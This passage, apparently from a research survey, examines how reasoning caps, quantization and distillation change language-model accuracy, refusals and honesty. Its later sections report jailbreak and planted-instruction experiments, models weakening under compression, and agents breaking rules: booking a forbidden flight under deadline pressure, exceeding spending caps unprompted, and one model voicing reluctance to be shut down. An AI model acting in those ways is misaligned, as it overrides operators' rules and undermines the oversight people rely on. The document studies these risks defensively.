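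The percentages are consistent with a set of about 30 problems, so DeepSeek's 7% and 47% would be 2 and 14 correct answers. Each limit was a percentage of the tokens the model normally used under that instruction, so the two conditions may have had different token limits. The large gaps are still unlikely to be due to chance, but because the models differed, an operator cannot assume that a cap that is safe for one model is safe for another.

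Su and colleagues suspect that an unfinished chain of reasoning misleads the model, for example by leaving a premise unresolved. Their score cannot confirm this because it counts a missing answer as wrong, so a model that ran out of tokens before answering scores the same as one that answered wrongly because of its unfinished reasoning.

### Reasoning a model can do without

A model whose reasoning is cut off can often still answer correctly if it is prompted to answer from what it has. In *Your Models Have Thought Enough*, Han, Huang and colleagues (2025) let a 7-billion-parameter model finish its reasoning on MATH-500, then kept only the first part of each chain. They added a sentence stating that the model had enough information, and had it answer. With the first 75% of the chain, the model still solved over 90% of the problems it had originally solved. With half, it solved about three-quarters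 of them, and with a quarter, nearly half. It also solved some problems it had originally gotten wrong.

These results make early stopping look somewhat easier than it is in deployment. Han and colleagues knew the length of each full chain before they cut it. A fixed cap leaves short chains whole and removes most of each long chain, and the long chains probably belong to the hardest problems.

Still, some reasoning is unnecessary. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (Zeng, Hua and colleagues, 2026) shows a reasoning chain in which Qwen3-4B works out the correct answer, 49, and checks it, then writes "Wait", rereads the question and generates about 700 more tokens without changing the result. An earlier "Wait" in the same chain had led the model to correct its misreading of the problem, so a rule that removed every hesitation would also remove useful corrections.

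Zeng and colleagues used the model's confidence in each token, relative to the rest of the response, to estimate which parts of a chain mattered. When a response ran too long during training, they discouraged the other parts by changing either the reward or the term that keeps the model close to its original behavior. They then compared the trained versions with the original model on four mathematics benchmarks.

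| Qwen3-4B version | Token cap | Average tokens used | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 8,192 | 6,132 | 62.4% |
| Original | 2,048 | 2,018 | 31.9% |
| Trained, changed closeness term | 8,192 | 1,886 | 61.0% |
| Trained, changed reward | 8,192 | 2,026 | 62.3% |

The hard cap cut off 93.3% of the original model's responses and lowered its score by 30.5 points. The trained versions used about the same number of tokens on average but lost at most 1.4 points, so most of the original model's loss came from having its reasoning cut off rather than from using fewer tokens.

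The trained versions averaged about 2,000 tokens under a cap of 8,192. On the AIME problems, they averaged 2,253 and 2,532, so a strict limit of 2,048 would still have cut off some responses. Training makes a model reach the cap less often, but an operator with a deadline still has to decide what happens when a response reaches the cap.

Too much pressure to shorten responses made Zeng and colleagues' models repeat themselves, and the responses grew longer while accuracy collapsed. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, lost 4.4 points under the changed reward even without such a collapse.

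### Passing the unfinished chain to a faster model

When a model's reasoning is cut off, a different model can give the answer. *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested this with Jev, a "System-1" decision model that writes no text and chooses from a fixed list of options in a single pass, typically in about 0.13 seconds. The researchers stopped seven reasoning models after 1,500 tokens on questions from five multiple-choice benchmarks. If a model had already answered, they kept its answer. Otherwise, Jev received the question, the options and roughly the last 1,000 tokens of reasoning.

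This gave an average accuracy of 75.8%, against 71.7% when the original models had to answer from their own unfinished chains and 76.9% when they reasoned to the end. Estimated average latency was 16.5 seconds with Jev and 72.6 seconds for the full run. Wang and colleagues calculated these times from stored responses and recorded generation speeds rather than by interrupting models live, so the saving in a real service could differ.

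The loss was small on average but larger on difficult questions. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the combination scored 6.3 points below the full run. Much of Jev's advantage comes from its own ability to answer. With no reasoning to read, it scored 68.0%, more than the original models did when forced to answer after 500 tokens. OpenAI's small GPT-6 Luna, reasoning briefly by itself, cost less in all of Wang and colleagues' 28 comparisons and was at least as accurate in 18. For many services, a small model that finishes reasoning may be a better choice than a large one that is cut off partway.

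The study also helps answer the question that *Broken Chains* leaves open. In one analysis, Wang and colleagues kept only cases in which Jev gave a usable answer both with and without the reasoning, so missing answers could not explain the result. Reading the first tenth of a chain corrected 6.2% of Jev's answers and changed 3.7% from right to wrong, so unfinished reasoning can mislead a model. On GPQA-Diamond, the first tenth made slightly more answers wrong than it corrected.

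### Wrong answers and missing answers

The hard cap lowers accuracy the most in these tests because it can remove the answer along with the reasoning. Forcing an answer recovers part of the loss, and training a model to finish sooner avoids most of it. Switching reasoning off works well for grade-school problems but can lower accuracy substantially on harder ones. In a separate test by Zeng and colleagues, Qwen3-4B scored 77.1% with a generous reasoning budget and 53.0% with reasoning switched off. All of these figures measure accuracy, not whether a model still refuses harmful requests.

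Accuracy alone is a poor guide to safety, because wrong and missing answers lower it equally. Suppose an application sends 1,000 GSM8K questions to Qwen3-8B with the 512-token cap that Nie and colleagues used. About 370 responses finish with a right answer, 4 finish with a wrong one, and 626 hit the cap. If the application extracts an answer from each of those 626 responses instead of leaving them blank, it gains about 199 right answers and 427 wrong ones. Accuracy rises from 37% to 57%, but the number of wrong answers rises from 4 to 431.

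If a right answer gains one unit and a blank gains nothing, extracting answers from cut-off reasoning is worthwhile only when a wrong answer loses less than 0.318/0.682, or about 0.47 units. That may hold for a trivia game, but not for an agent deciding whether to delete a database, where a blank leaves the data in place and a wrong answer may destroy it.

A similar trade-off appears when models act. *Sanzaru* (2026) tests teams of agents that have to take the right actions on a simulated bomb. With reasoning off, Qwen3.8-Flash succeeded in 44 of 216 episodes, ran out of time in 75 and took a wrong action in 97. With up to 4,096 tokens of reasoning, it succeeded in 66 (30.6%), ran out of time in 41 and took a wrong action in 109. The limited reasoning helped overall, but about a third of the avoided timeouts became wrong actions. Without a cap, the success rate was 59.7%.

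The model's stated confidence may not reveal the problem. In *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Flash's overconfidence on climate statements rose from 6 to 21.3 percentage points as its reasoning budget grew from 0 to 384 tokens. *S1Arena-MM* (2026) found that up to 2,048 tokens of reasoning made all 13 tested models more accurate on images, but worsened the Brier score, which measures how well stated probabilities match outcomes, for 10 of them. These results show that the same stated confidence can mean different things at different budgets. *ThinkJev* (2026), a method for reading off an answer at several points in one chain, therefore adjusts the confidence separately at each point. The first two studies do not show that cut chains produce more confidence than complete ones.

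An unfinished chain of reasoning is a simpler warning sign. In Nie and colleagues' test, answers were 99.0% accurate when the chain finished and 31.8% accurate when it did not. An "incomplete" status or an empty answer makes the cut visible, but the system still has to respond safely. For example, a monitor that returns nothing when cut off may let a harmful action through. If the model is forced to answer when its reasoning is interrupted, the result can look exactly like a finished answer. The software that interrupts the reasoning should therefore record the cut and send that record with the answer, so that an agent can hold a risky command until the model has had time to finish.

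## Whether shorter reasoning makes language models less safe

Shortening a model's reasoning can make its answers less accurate. It may also change the model's behavior, such as whether it refuses to help with a crime or obeys an instruction that a stranger planted in a web page. Experiments on this seem to contradict one another. Early OpenAI reasoning models became harder to manipulate when they reasoned longer, while several open models gave their safest responses when they did not reason at all. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what the models had to work out and which part of their output the researchers scored.

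### Time to apply a policy

A model may know a rule but fail to notice that it applies to an unusual request. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) argue that more reasoning helps the model notice. More reasoning cannot supply a rule that nobody wrote or that the model never learned.

"Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness" reports tests of OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini at several levels of reasoning. In one test, the model had to solve a math problem and ignore a marked block of text, which an attacker filled with material meant to produce a particular wrong answer. Longer attacks succeeded more often, but the success rate for an attack of any fixed length fell toward zero as the model reasoned more. In most settings, the same thing happened with instructions planted in a web page the model was reading.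 Neither model had been trained against these attacks.

Forty people also attacked o1-preview directly, without knowing which of five reasoning levels they faced. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts to get a forbidden response at the lowest level, about 16 at each of the three middle levels, and 22.6 at the highest. Of the prompts that had succeeded at other levels, 36% also worked at the lowest level and 19% at the highest.

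Smaller open models show a similar effect. In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) set reasoning budgets from 100 to 16,000 tokens. They forced an answer when the budget ran out and made the model continue if it was about to stop early. At the largest budget, QwQ-32B ignored about 75% of the instructions planted in its input, compared with about 35% at the smallest. It also protected a secret in its prompt about 80% of the time, up from 60%. The prompts stated the rule against following planted instructions, so the models only had to apply it.

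Reasoning made the largest difference when a request's harm was hard to see. Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026), in *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, tested models on inputs from which they had to infer an unstated harmful aim. With 64,000-token inputs, OpenAI's open model GPT-oss-120b responded safely in 12% of cases at low reasoning effort, 40% at medium and 63% at high. With short inputs, the figures were 72%, 91% and 92%. When the input stated the same aims outright, the model responded safely at least 98% of the time at its standard setting, even with long inputs.

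For the smaller GPT-oss-20b, Fu and colleagues also used the reasoning to sort the failures, in inputs of 16,000 tokens:

| Effort | Average reasoning length | Safe response | Did not recognize the harm | Gave a warning but complied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 311 characters | 7% | 72.7% | 20.3% |
| Medium | 1,949 characters | 60% | 21.7% | 17.7% |
| High | 3,884 characters | 76% | 13.0% | 10.0% |

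At low effort, the model usually pieced the request together without recognizing it as harmful. The sorting relies on what the model wrote, so it does not prove that recognition caused the improvement. The scoring was also lenient, since a response counted as unsafe only if it fully carried out the harmful aim. Even so, the drop from 76% to 7% is too large to ignore. An operator who lowers the effort setting to process long documents faster could lose most of the model's protection against hidden harm, and a safety test that uses only openly harmful requests would not reveal this loss.

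### Attacks that reasoning does not stop

Zaremba and colleagues found an exception when they let an attacking program rewrite a harmful request up to 25 times, learning from each failure. The program succeeded within a few attempts at every level of reasoning, often by removing any sign of bad intent. For example, it turned a request about hiding dangerous plans into a general question about privacy tools. The researchers attribute these successes to a mismatch between their grader and the model's policy, because answering the rewritten question may not break any rule. Longer reasoning can help a model apply a clear policy more reliably, but the model still has to guess what a vague policy requires.

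Very long reasoning can also be a bad sign. At every level except the lowest, attacks succeeded more often in the 5% of cases where the model reasoned longest than in the typical case. In those cases, the model seemed to get stuck in unproductive loops. A limit that stops only these outliers might therefore do little harm to safety, though the researchers did not test one.

In a few tests, attacks failed at very low levels of reasoning, succeeded more often at somewhat higher levels, and failed again at higher levels still. The attacker in these tests wanted the model to give the right answer multiplied by seven, which the model probably could not compute without reasoning. A model with a tiny reasoning budget can look safe because it cannot do what the attacker wants.

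### Safer responses without reasoning

The best evidence in favor of less reasoning comes from *SafeChain* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2025). *SafeChain* tested Qwen and Llama models that DeepSeek had trained on long chains of reasoning from its large model, R1. The prompts came from StrongReject, which contains plainly harmful requests, and WildJailbreak, which disguises such requests with tactics taken from real conversations. The researchers let each model reason as usual, gave it an empty reasoning section, started it with one short sentence of reasoning, or made it continue well past its normal stopping point. The table gives the share of safe responses for some of the models.

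| Model and test | Usual reasoning | Empty | One sentence | Forced to continue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-1.5B, StrongReject | 19.2% | 95.2% | 71.2% | 31.0% |
| R1-7B, StrongReject | 36.4% | 99.7% | 94.2% | 42.2% |
| R1-70B, StrongReject | 55.3% | 99.7% | 99.7% | 86.9% |
| R1-7B, WildJailbreak | 49.6% | 89.2% | 64.0% | 52.0% |
| R1-70B, WildJailbreak | 67.2% | 98.8% | 94.8% | 73.6% |

Every model was much safer with empty reasoning than with its usual reasoning. No other option was safer than empty reasoning, though one sentence of reasoning was about as safe for the larger models on StrongReject. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the models have a strong safety instinct, which the reasoning then overrides. But forcing the models to keep reasoning also made them safer than usual. Safety therefore does not rise or fall steadily with length, and an operator cannot use these results to predict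 how safe a model will be at a budget between one sentence and the usual length.

Part of the safety gain from emptying the reasoning section comes from the scoring. Jiang and colleagues judged the reasoning and the answer together, so a response that considered a harmful plan and then refused could count as unsafe. When they judged the two parts separately on StrongReject, 22.4% of responses combined unsafe reasoning with a safe answer. Emptying the reasoning section would remove every such case even if the answers stayed the same. The scoring cannot explain the whole gain, because 36.5% of the answers were themselves unsafe, while with empty reasoning at most 4.8% of responses to these prompts were unsafe in any of the six models tested.

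The experiment also does not measure how often the model refuses harmless requests. A model that refused everything would score 100% on both sets of prompts, so the scores are not enough to conclude that empty reasoning improves the model's judgment.

### When users can read the reasoning

Wu and colleagues repeated their tests, this time counting a failure whenever the reasoning contained forbidden material, whatever the final answer. Under this scoring, more reasoning made every result worse. One 14-billion-parameter model's robustness against planted instructions fell from about 90% with 100 tokens of reasoning to below 20% with 16,000. For harmful requests, the models' robustness fell by 20 to 40 points.

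Simple probability predicts this. If each token has at least a chance *p* of revealing something forbidden, the chance that a chain of *L* tokens does so is at least

1 − (1 − *p*)^*L*.

If each token independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a leak, the chance of at least one leak is about 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000. Real tokens don't all carry the same risk, but adding tokens to a text can't reduce the chance that it contains a leak.

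A secret that appears in the reasoning but not in the answer leaks only if someone outside the company can read the reasoning. Wu and colleagues also point out that some models call tools while they reason, so a bad step can take effect before the model reaches a safer conclusion. For such an agent, a safe final answer is little evidence that its earlier actions were safe.

### Plain requests, hidden harm and training

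Whether a model will refuse a plainly harmful request seems to be settled early in its reasoning. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) tested four open models on 2,500 harmful and 2,885 harmless prompts. They trained a probe on each model's internal state at the first token of reasoning to predict whether the model would eventually refuse. The probe's balanced accuracy was 76% to 88%, where guessing gives 50%. They also cut chains of reasoning after the first fifth and generated eight responses from each, which nearly always matched in whether they refused.

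Turning reasoning on changed the usual outcome for at most 30% of prompts, and no model got better at both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. With reasoning on, three of the models complied more often with both kinds of request, while GPT-oss-20b refused both more often. So an operator who turns reasoning off may see fewer harmful responses and more mistaken refusals, or the reverse, depending on the model.

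These findings fit those of Wu and colleagues, whose models refused harmful requests about equally often at every reasoning budget when only the final answer was scored. Qwen3-8B's refusal rate stayed near 70% from 100 tokens to 16,000. Capping reasoning probably has little effect on such refusals, provided the system still gets an answer from the model. The results of Fu and colleagues need not conflict with this, even though both teams tested GPT-oss-20b. A model can react to harm stated in the prompt before it starts reasoning, but if it must combine several facts to find the harm, a short budget may run out first.

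Training explains more of the disagreement. The models in *SafeChain* had learned from long chains of reasoning that evidently did not teach them to reason safely. When Jiang and colleagues trained R1-7B further on 40,000 examples of safe reasoning, its StrongReject score rose from 36.4% to 53.4% with reasoning on, and it mostly kept its math and coding performance. Training on safe responses without reasoning raised the score to 95.2% but lowered the model's result on one coding test from 39.3% to 14.5%. Fu and colleagues found that one safety-trained version of the same model responded safely to 82.3% of the requests with hidden harm, up from 34.2%, but refused 41.2% of harmless requests in a separate test, up from 1.6%.

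*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) proposes as a general rule that extra reasoning adds the most robustness to models that are already robust. Jiang and colleagues' results on StrongReject roughly follow this rule. When forced to continue reasoning, the three largest models they tested this way gained 26 to 32 points, while the three smallest, which started out less safe, gained 6 to 15. On WildJailbreak, however, the smallest model gained the most. Size alone is a poor predictor of the gain, and *Get RICH or Die Scaling* likewise reports that model scale does not explain its results.

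Operators could therefore set the reasoning budget by the kind of input. A model needs little reasoning to answer a short, plain question safely, but it needs more for a long document or a web page from an unknown source, which may contain planted instructions or a harmful purpose that isn't clear from any single sentence. Most of these experiments used models from 2024 and 2025, so operators would have to measure the effect again on the model and effort settings they use.

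### Honesty and the wish to keep running

Safe behavior includes honesty as well as refusal. In *Think Before You Lie*, Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2026) gave models dilemmas in which being honest means losing something. In one, a manager praises an employee for a colleague's analysis, and the employee will lose a raise by correcting the mistake. Without reasoning, the models favored the honest option about 80% of the time. They became more honest when they reasoned first, and generally more so as the required length of the reasoning rose from one sentence to 64. In earlier experiments, by contrast, people tended to become less honest when they had time to think.

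Yuan and colleagues found that dishonest answers were less stable than honest ones. Rewording the question, sampling again or adding random noise to the model's internal activations turned many dishonest answers into honest ones but changed few honest ones. They suggest that generating more text works in the same way, by giving the model more chances to drift toward its stable answer. The reasoning often read like a balanced list of pros and cons, so the models do not seem to have argued themselves into honesty. If more text does help in this way, a short budget would leave more dishonest answers in place. The test measured which option a model recommends in a written story, which may differ from what the model does when it could itself gain from lying.

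Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, looked for tasks on which longer reasoning makes models worse. In one of the ordinary puzzles, which asked for a count of two pieces of fruit in a prompt full of irrelevant numbers, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from nearly perfect without reasoning to about 85% to 90% with long reasoning. Other tasks asked about the model's attitudes, including whether it would mind being switched off. Claude Sonnet 4's share of answers accepting shutdown fell from 60% to 47% as its reasoning grew longer. Without reasoning, it tended to deny having any preference about shutdown. With a small reasoning budget, it already acknowledged a preference for continuing, mostly in practical terms. With a large budget, it expressed reluctance to stop in more emotional language, while often doubting whether the feeling was real.

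This is a weak argument for short reasoning. OpenAI's o3 moved slightly the other way, from 72% to 76%, DeepSeek R1 hardly changed, and most of the other safety questions gave flat or noisy results. Sonnet 4 also only chose between two written answers and took no action to prevent a shutdown. If it already had the preference, switching reasoning off may have hidden the preference without removing it. Gema and colleagues draw the more useful lesson that developers should test safety at every reasoning length they intend to allow. A model tested only with short reasoning may behave differently when a customer raises the reasoning budget, and Fu and colleagues' results show that the reverse can happen too.

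### Agents under a stated deadline

Merely knowing about a time limit can also affect an agent. The agent may have enough tokens to follow every rule and still break one because the task description mentions that time is short.

Jiang and Tang (2026), in *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure*, gave agents tasks in which obeying the rules made the user's goal hard or impossible to reach. In one task, the agent had to get a traveler to Tokyo by 09:00 without booking a flight. When the task was worded urgently, the agent searched the trains, found that the fastest would arrive five hours late, and booked a flight "as an exception." Without the urgent wording, it again found no permitted route and told the user so.

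Across all tasks, GPT-4o's rule compliance rate fell from 71.1% under low pressure to 54.5% under high pressure. Its success rate rose from 60.9% to 69.0%, because a task could count as a success even if the agent broke a rule to finish it. An operator who watched only the success rate would have concluded that pressure improved the model. Gemini 2.5 Pro's compliance fell further, from 69.2% to 46.8%, and its success rate also fell.

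In Jiang and Tang's experiments, having agents criticize their own plans before acting did not appear to help them comply under pressure. The differences were small, with GPT-4o's compliance falling by 18.0 points with self-criticism and 16.6 without it, and Qwen3-32B's by 12.2 with it and 13.0 without. Jiang and Tang argue that reasoning makes the problem worse, since stronger models wrote more elaborate excuses, but their evidence for this is thin.

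Hiding signs of urgency from the part of the agent that plans worked better, at least for Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose loss shrank from 22.4 to 12.5 points. GPT-4o's loss shrank only from 16.6 to 14.6 points. Operators could similarly enforce a deadline in the surrounding software without telling the model about it. But a model unaware of its deadline cannot plan to finish in time, so the software is more likely to have to cut it off.

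These tests pressured agents by combining urgency with blocked options. The deadline was part of the scenario and did not limit the agent's own computation, so the results do not measure how often an agent skips a check because it is running out of tokens. Measuring that would require giving agents the same task and budget, telling only some of them about the limit, and then varying the real budget separately.

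They would also need a group under no pressure, because agents break rules even without pressure. In the simulated economies of *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (2026), eight models broke rules at rates of 10.1% to 29.5% when nobody had asked or pressed them to. GPT-5.4 did so at a rate of 11.4% when left alone and 9.4% when another character pressed it to. Every model refused an outright request to exceed a spending or risk cap, but several exceeded one unprompted while pursuing a target return.

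### Less for overseers to read

Short reasoning also makes a model harder to supervise. The agent in the Tokyo example wrote that the strict policy would lead to failure and that it had to put the user's arrival first. A monitor that reads this can tell that the agent knew the rule and chose to break it, and can stop the booking. With reasoning switched off, the log would contain only a flight reservation.

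The *SafeChain* figures give a rough idea of how useful such text is. About 95% of unsafe answers on StrongReject, and about 85% on WildJailbreak, followed unsafe reasoning. A monitor that judged the reasoning as accurately as the researchers' classifier could catch most unsafe answers before the model wrote them. It would also raise false alarms, since 39% of the unsafe reasoning on StrongReject ended in a safe answer. That share may be lower for newer models. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) reports that most frontier models rarely produce harmful reasoning, and that when they do, the answer tends to become more harmful too.

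Deceptive answers are harder to predict from a model's reasoning than honest ones. Yuan and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Flash to predict another model's choice from its reasoning, after removing any part that gave the choice away. After nearly 1,000 words of text, Gemini identified about 97% of the reasoning chains that led to honest answers but only 53% of those that led to deceptive ones. As a monitor, it would wrongly flag about 3% of honest answers, which makes it useful as a warning, but a system that relied on it alone would miss almost half of the deceptive ones.

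The drawback of longer reasoning is mainly delay. In Fu and colleagues' test, GPT-oss-20b's chain of thought averaged about 80 tokens at low effort and 970 at high effort, assuming roughly four characters per token. At 50 tokens per second, that takes under 2 seconds at low effort and about 19 seconds at high effort. Users can often wait that long for one answer, but using high effort at every step would add about half an hour to a 100-step agent task. The agent's operator therefore has a reason to save long reasoning for steps that are hard to undo.

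Longer reasoning text does not always describe a model's decision more accurately. Ri and colleagues examined the points where a model seemed to switch between refusing and complying, and found that the outcome was already settled in about 74% of them. Their probe avoids this problem because it uses the model's internal state instead of the text, and it works however short the reasoning is. But it predicts whether the model will comply, not whether complying would be harmful, and it cannot describe an agent's plan.

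Zaremba and colleagues found that an attacker can sometimes get a model to reason less, which makes other attacks more likely to succeed. They note that a monitor can flag unusually short reasoning. A system could use that flag to hold a risky action when the model has reasoned far less than it normally does on the same kind of task. This works only if the operator's own budget doesn't already keep all reasoning short.

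## Smaller, compressed and fallback models

An operator can reduce latency without shortening a model's reasoning by switching to a smaller or compressed model, which needs less computation per token. The replacement may respond differently to dangerous requests even when its ordinary answers look the same.

### Ways to make a model cheaper

The most direct way to reduce latency and compute is to use a model with fewer parameters, the numbers (also called weights) that a model learns in training. Developers often produce such a model by *distillation*, which trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher". The student learns only what those outputs show, so a student trained on worked math problems learns little about when to refuse a request.

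Quantization keeps all the parameters but rounds them. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a simple 8-bit version. For each row of weights, the software chooses a scale *s* that maps the largest weight to 448, the largest number the format can hold. It then rounds every weight *w* in the row:

*s* = max|*w*| / 448,  *q* = round(*w* / *s*).

The model stores *q* and computes with *s* × *q* in place of *w*. A 4-bit format offers at most sixteen values per weight, so the rounding errors are much larger. Beam's weights take up 934 GiB at 16 bits, 469 GiB at 8 bits and about 274 GiB in the 4-bit version. With eight requests running at once on eight GPUs, the 16-bit version generates 126 tokens per second for each user and the 4-bit version generates 199. At those speeds, 2,000 tokens of reasoning take about 16 seconds with the 16-bit version and 10 seconds with the 4-bit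 version.

A model can also skip some of its layers, the successive stages of computation that process each token. In *FBS*, Wang (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to decide which layers each token needs. It skipped 36% of them on average, and latency fell from 760 to 532 ms with no loss of benchmark accuracy. The training rewarded skipping as long as the right answers to multiple-choice questions stayed as likely as before. That reward did not discourage the model from skipping computation that a refusal depends on. *When Reasoning Meets Compression* (2025) covers another method, pruning, which removes weights altogether.

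### How a smaller model comes to answer

A developer may choose a small model for speed from the start. In that case, the developer at least knows which model to test.

With routing, a classifier reads each request and sends the ones that look easy to the small model. The classifier has to decide quickly, so it may mistake a request with a hidden harmful aim for an easy one. Fu and colleagues' results suggest that such requests are the ones that most need a model with time to reason.

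A service can also switch to a smaller model when its servers are full or a user reaches a usage limit. The switch then depends on traffic or past use rather than on the request, so a dangerous request can reach the smaller model as easily as a harmless one. The switch can also happen in the middle of a long agent task, leaving the smaller model to finish a plan the larger one began.

### The Argonne experiment

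Balaji, Chen and colleagues at Argonne National Laboratory tested shorter reasoning and quantization together in *Evaluating the Safety and Skill Reasoning of Large Reasoning Models* (2025). They used two L1 models, with 1.5 and 8 billion parameters, already trained to reason for a requested number of tokens. Because that training had used only math and science, and the smaller model's safety was poor, they trained both models further on the SafeChain examples of safe reasoning. Each example included an instruction to think for a random number of tokens up to 4,000. The reward combined a penalty for missing the requested length with a safety score from Llama Guard 3, a model that classifies responses as safe or unsafe.

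They then reduced the weights to 8 or 4 bits with GPTQ, a method that adjusts weights to compensate for rounding errors, and gave each version 60 jailbreak prompts from StrongReject. They requested reasoning lengths of 512, 1,024, 2,048 and 3,600 tokens. Both the original and the compressed models became safer as they reasoned longer. At 512 tokens, 4-bit weights cut the share of safe responses from 40% to 10%, or from 24 prompts to 6. The 8-bit weights lowered that share by 3 to 7 percentage points, or only about two to four prompts.

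The 4-bit version of L1 also did much worse on math, science and law-school admission questions, so Balaji and colleagues left 4-bit weights out of their final comparison. There they tested whether a compressed model can make up for its losses by using the time it saves to do more reasoning. On the jailbreak prompts, the 1.5B model generated 71.6 tokens per second at full precision and 107.3 with 8-bit weights, so the compressed model could produce about 50% more reasoning tokens in the same time.

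Balaji and colleagues compared 2,048 tokens from the 8-bit model, which took 19.08 seconds, with 1,024 tokens from the original, which took 14.91 seconds. The 8-bit model scored 1.4% lower, a difference of about one prompt. They conclude that a quantized model can perform on par with the original within a fixed time, but the 8-bit model had 28% more time in this comparison. In 14.91 seconds it could have written about 1,600 tokens, a length they did not test. Their result for the 8B model is more useful to an operator. When both versions reasoned for 2,048 tokens, the 8-bit version scored 2% lower and finished sooner. They report a time saving of 16.4%, although the speeds they list imply about 31%.

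The drop from 40% to 10% is too large to be chance, but it comes from small models and a single set of 60 prompts. Llama Guard 3 was both the training reward and the judge, so the models may have learned to satisfy that classifier in ways a person would not call safe. The researchers did not measure how often the models refused harmless requests.

### Whether the 4-bit result holds for other models

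Compression has lowered refusal rates by as much or more in other small models. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested many compressed versions of six models with up to about 7 billion parameters. Eleven of the versions used GPTQ or AWQ, both common 4-bit methods. In seven of those eleven, the refusal rate fell by 12 to 68 percentage points, while the quality of ordinary answers, measured by their similarity to reference texts, stayed within two points of the original or improved.

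| Model | 4-bit method | Change in quality score | Change in refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | AWQ | +8.3 | −61.8 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | GPTQ | +8.5 | −68.2 |
| Phi-2 | GPTQ | +3.2 | −55.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | AWQ | −0.8 | −22.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | GPTQ | 0.0 | −20.9 |
| Mistral-7B | AWQ | −1.5 | −15.9 |
| Mistral-7B | GPTQ | −0.3 | −12.3 |

An operator who checked only quality would probably have approved all seven. The largest model here lost the least, but Phi-2 lost far more than the 3B Llama, which is about the same size. The method mattered too. Builds in Q4_K_M, a popular 4-bit format for running models on personal computers, changed the refusal rate by less than three points in all six models, as scored by a judge model.

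Quantization can make a model refuse less or more. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, compared three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters with their 4-bit copies. When Kaya supplied the first eight tokens of a compliant reply, the original Qwen2.5-3B went on to produce harmful content for 18.0% of requests and the 4-bit copy for 24.2%, according to a judge model. Kaya's own labels gave a larger increase of 19.4 points, with a wide margin of error. Llama-3.2-3B complied with fewer jailbreak prompts after quantization, 34.8% compared with 45.0% before. It also refused more harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, so it had not become better at recognizing harm. The third model, Qwen3-4B, showed no significant change.

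To find the cause, Kaya treated quantization as an error *E* added to the original weights *W*, and built uncompressed models with weights

*W* + *aE*,

where *a* = 1 reproduces the 4-bit model, *a* = ½ halves the error and *a* = −1 reverses it. Other versions added the same errors in shuffled order, or random noise of the same size. The shuffled and random errors moved refusal by up to several points in either direction but averaged close to zero. Scaling the real error changed behavior almost in proportion to *a*, and reversing it appeared to reverse the effect. The direction of the change therefore seems to depend on exactly how a particular build rounds its weights. This would explain why audits disagree, and it means that a good result for one 4-bit build says little about another build of the same model.

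Compression can make a model seem less safe partly because it makes the model less capable. *Jagged Robustness* (Agnihotri, Xu and Vath, 2026) found that 4-bit weights raised Qwen3-1.7B's compliance with harmful requests from 56.7% to 77.6%, but also raised the share of incoherent, repetitive responses from 3% to 42%. When asked for an insult, the model repeated variations on the word "insinuating". The larger Qwen3-4B stayed coherent. Its compliance with harmful requests rose from 14.7% to 19.0%, and its compliance with requests to deceive someone rose from 42.7% to 53.7%. The increase for deception is more worrying, because these requests were subtler and a coherent deception is more useful than incoherent text.

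The best evidence on a large model, however, suggests that compression need not reduce safety. Beam has 501 billion parameters and uses 23.4 billion of them for each token. In Reflection AI's own safety tests, it refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests at 16 bits, 89.7% at 8 bits and 88.5% at 4 bits. It complied with about 82% of harmless requests in every version, so a rise in blanket refusals did not hide a loss of safety. Reflection AI rounded only the "expert" layers to 4 bits, some of which process each token, and chose the rounding scales using 32.8 million tokens of typical agent work. Rounding every layer with a single command might give a worse result. The safety figures are also averages, which could hide a loss on one kind of harm.

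Larger models may generally tolerate rounding better. *K2-Horizon* (2026) reports that using 4-bit weights and activations lowered scores on ability benchmarks by 0.6 points for a 375-billion-parameter model and 1.1 points for a 32-billion-parameter model. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) found that a 4-bit Llama-3.1-8B lost 3.8 points on math but only 1.3 on general knowledge. None of these figures measures refusal, which Kadadekar found can collapse even when ability does not decline.

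The Argonne result is therefore a reason for caution with small models at 4 bits, but it does not hold for every 4-bit model. The evidence for 8-bit weights is more consistent. They did little harm to Balaji and colleagues' models, left Beam's refusals intact and caused no significant change in Kaya's tests. An operator with enough memory can avoid most of the risk by using 8-bit weights.

### What students fail to learn

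Distillation can weaken refusals even when it is meant to strengthen them. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) describes an attempt to transfer safe behavior from OpenAI's o1-mini, on which only 3.1% of jailbreak prompts succeeded. The success rate rose from 5.0% to 19.7% for Gemma-2-2B and from 12.5% to 13.9% for Llama-3-8B after they were trained on o1-mini's responses.

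*Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs* (2025) describes an 8B Llama model trained on answers from a medical model, Meditron-7B. The student gave unsafe responses to 43 of 50 harmful medical prompts, compared with 33 for its teacher and 23 for the same Llama model before this training. The student was no smaller than its teacher, so its size cannot explain the loss of safety. The training seems to have made Llama less cautious. Other kinds of further training might do the same, so this result does not show that learning from a teacher is especially harmful.

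### Model size and model generation

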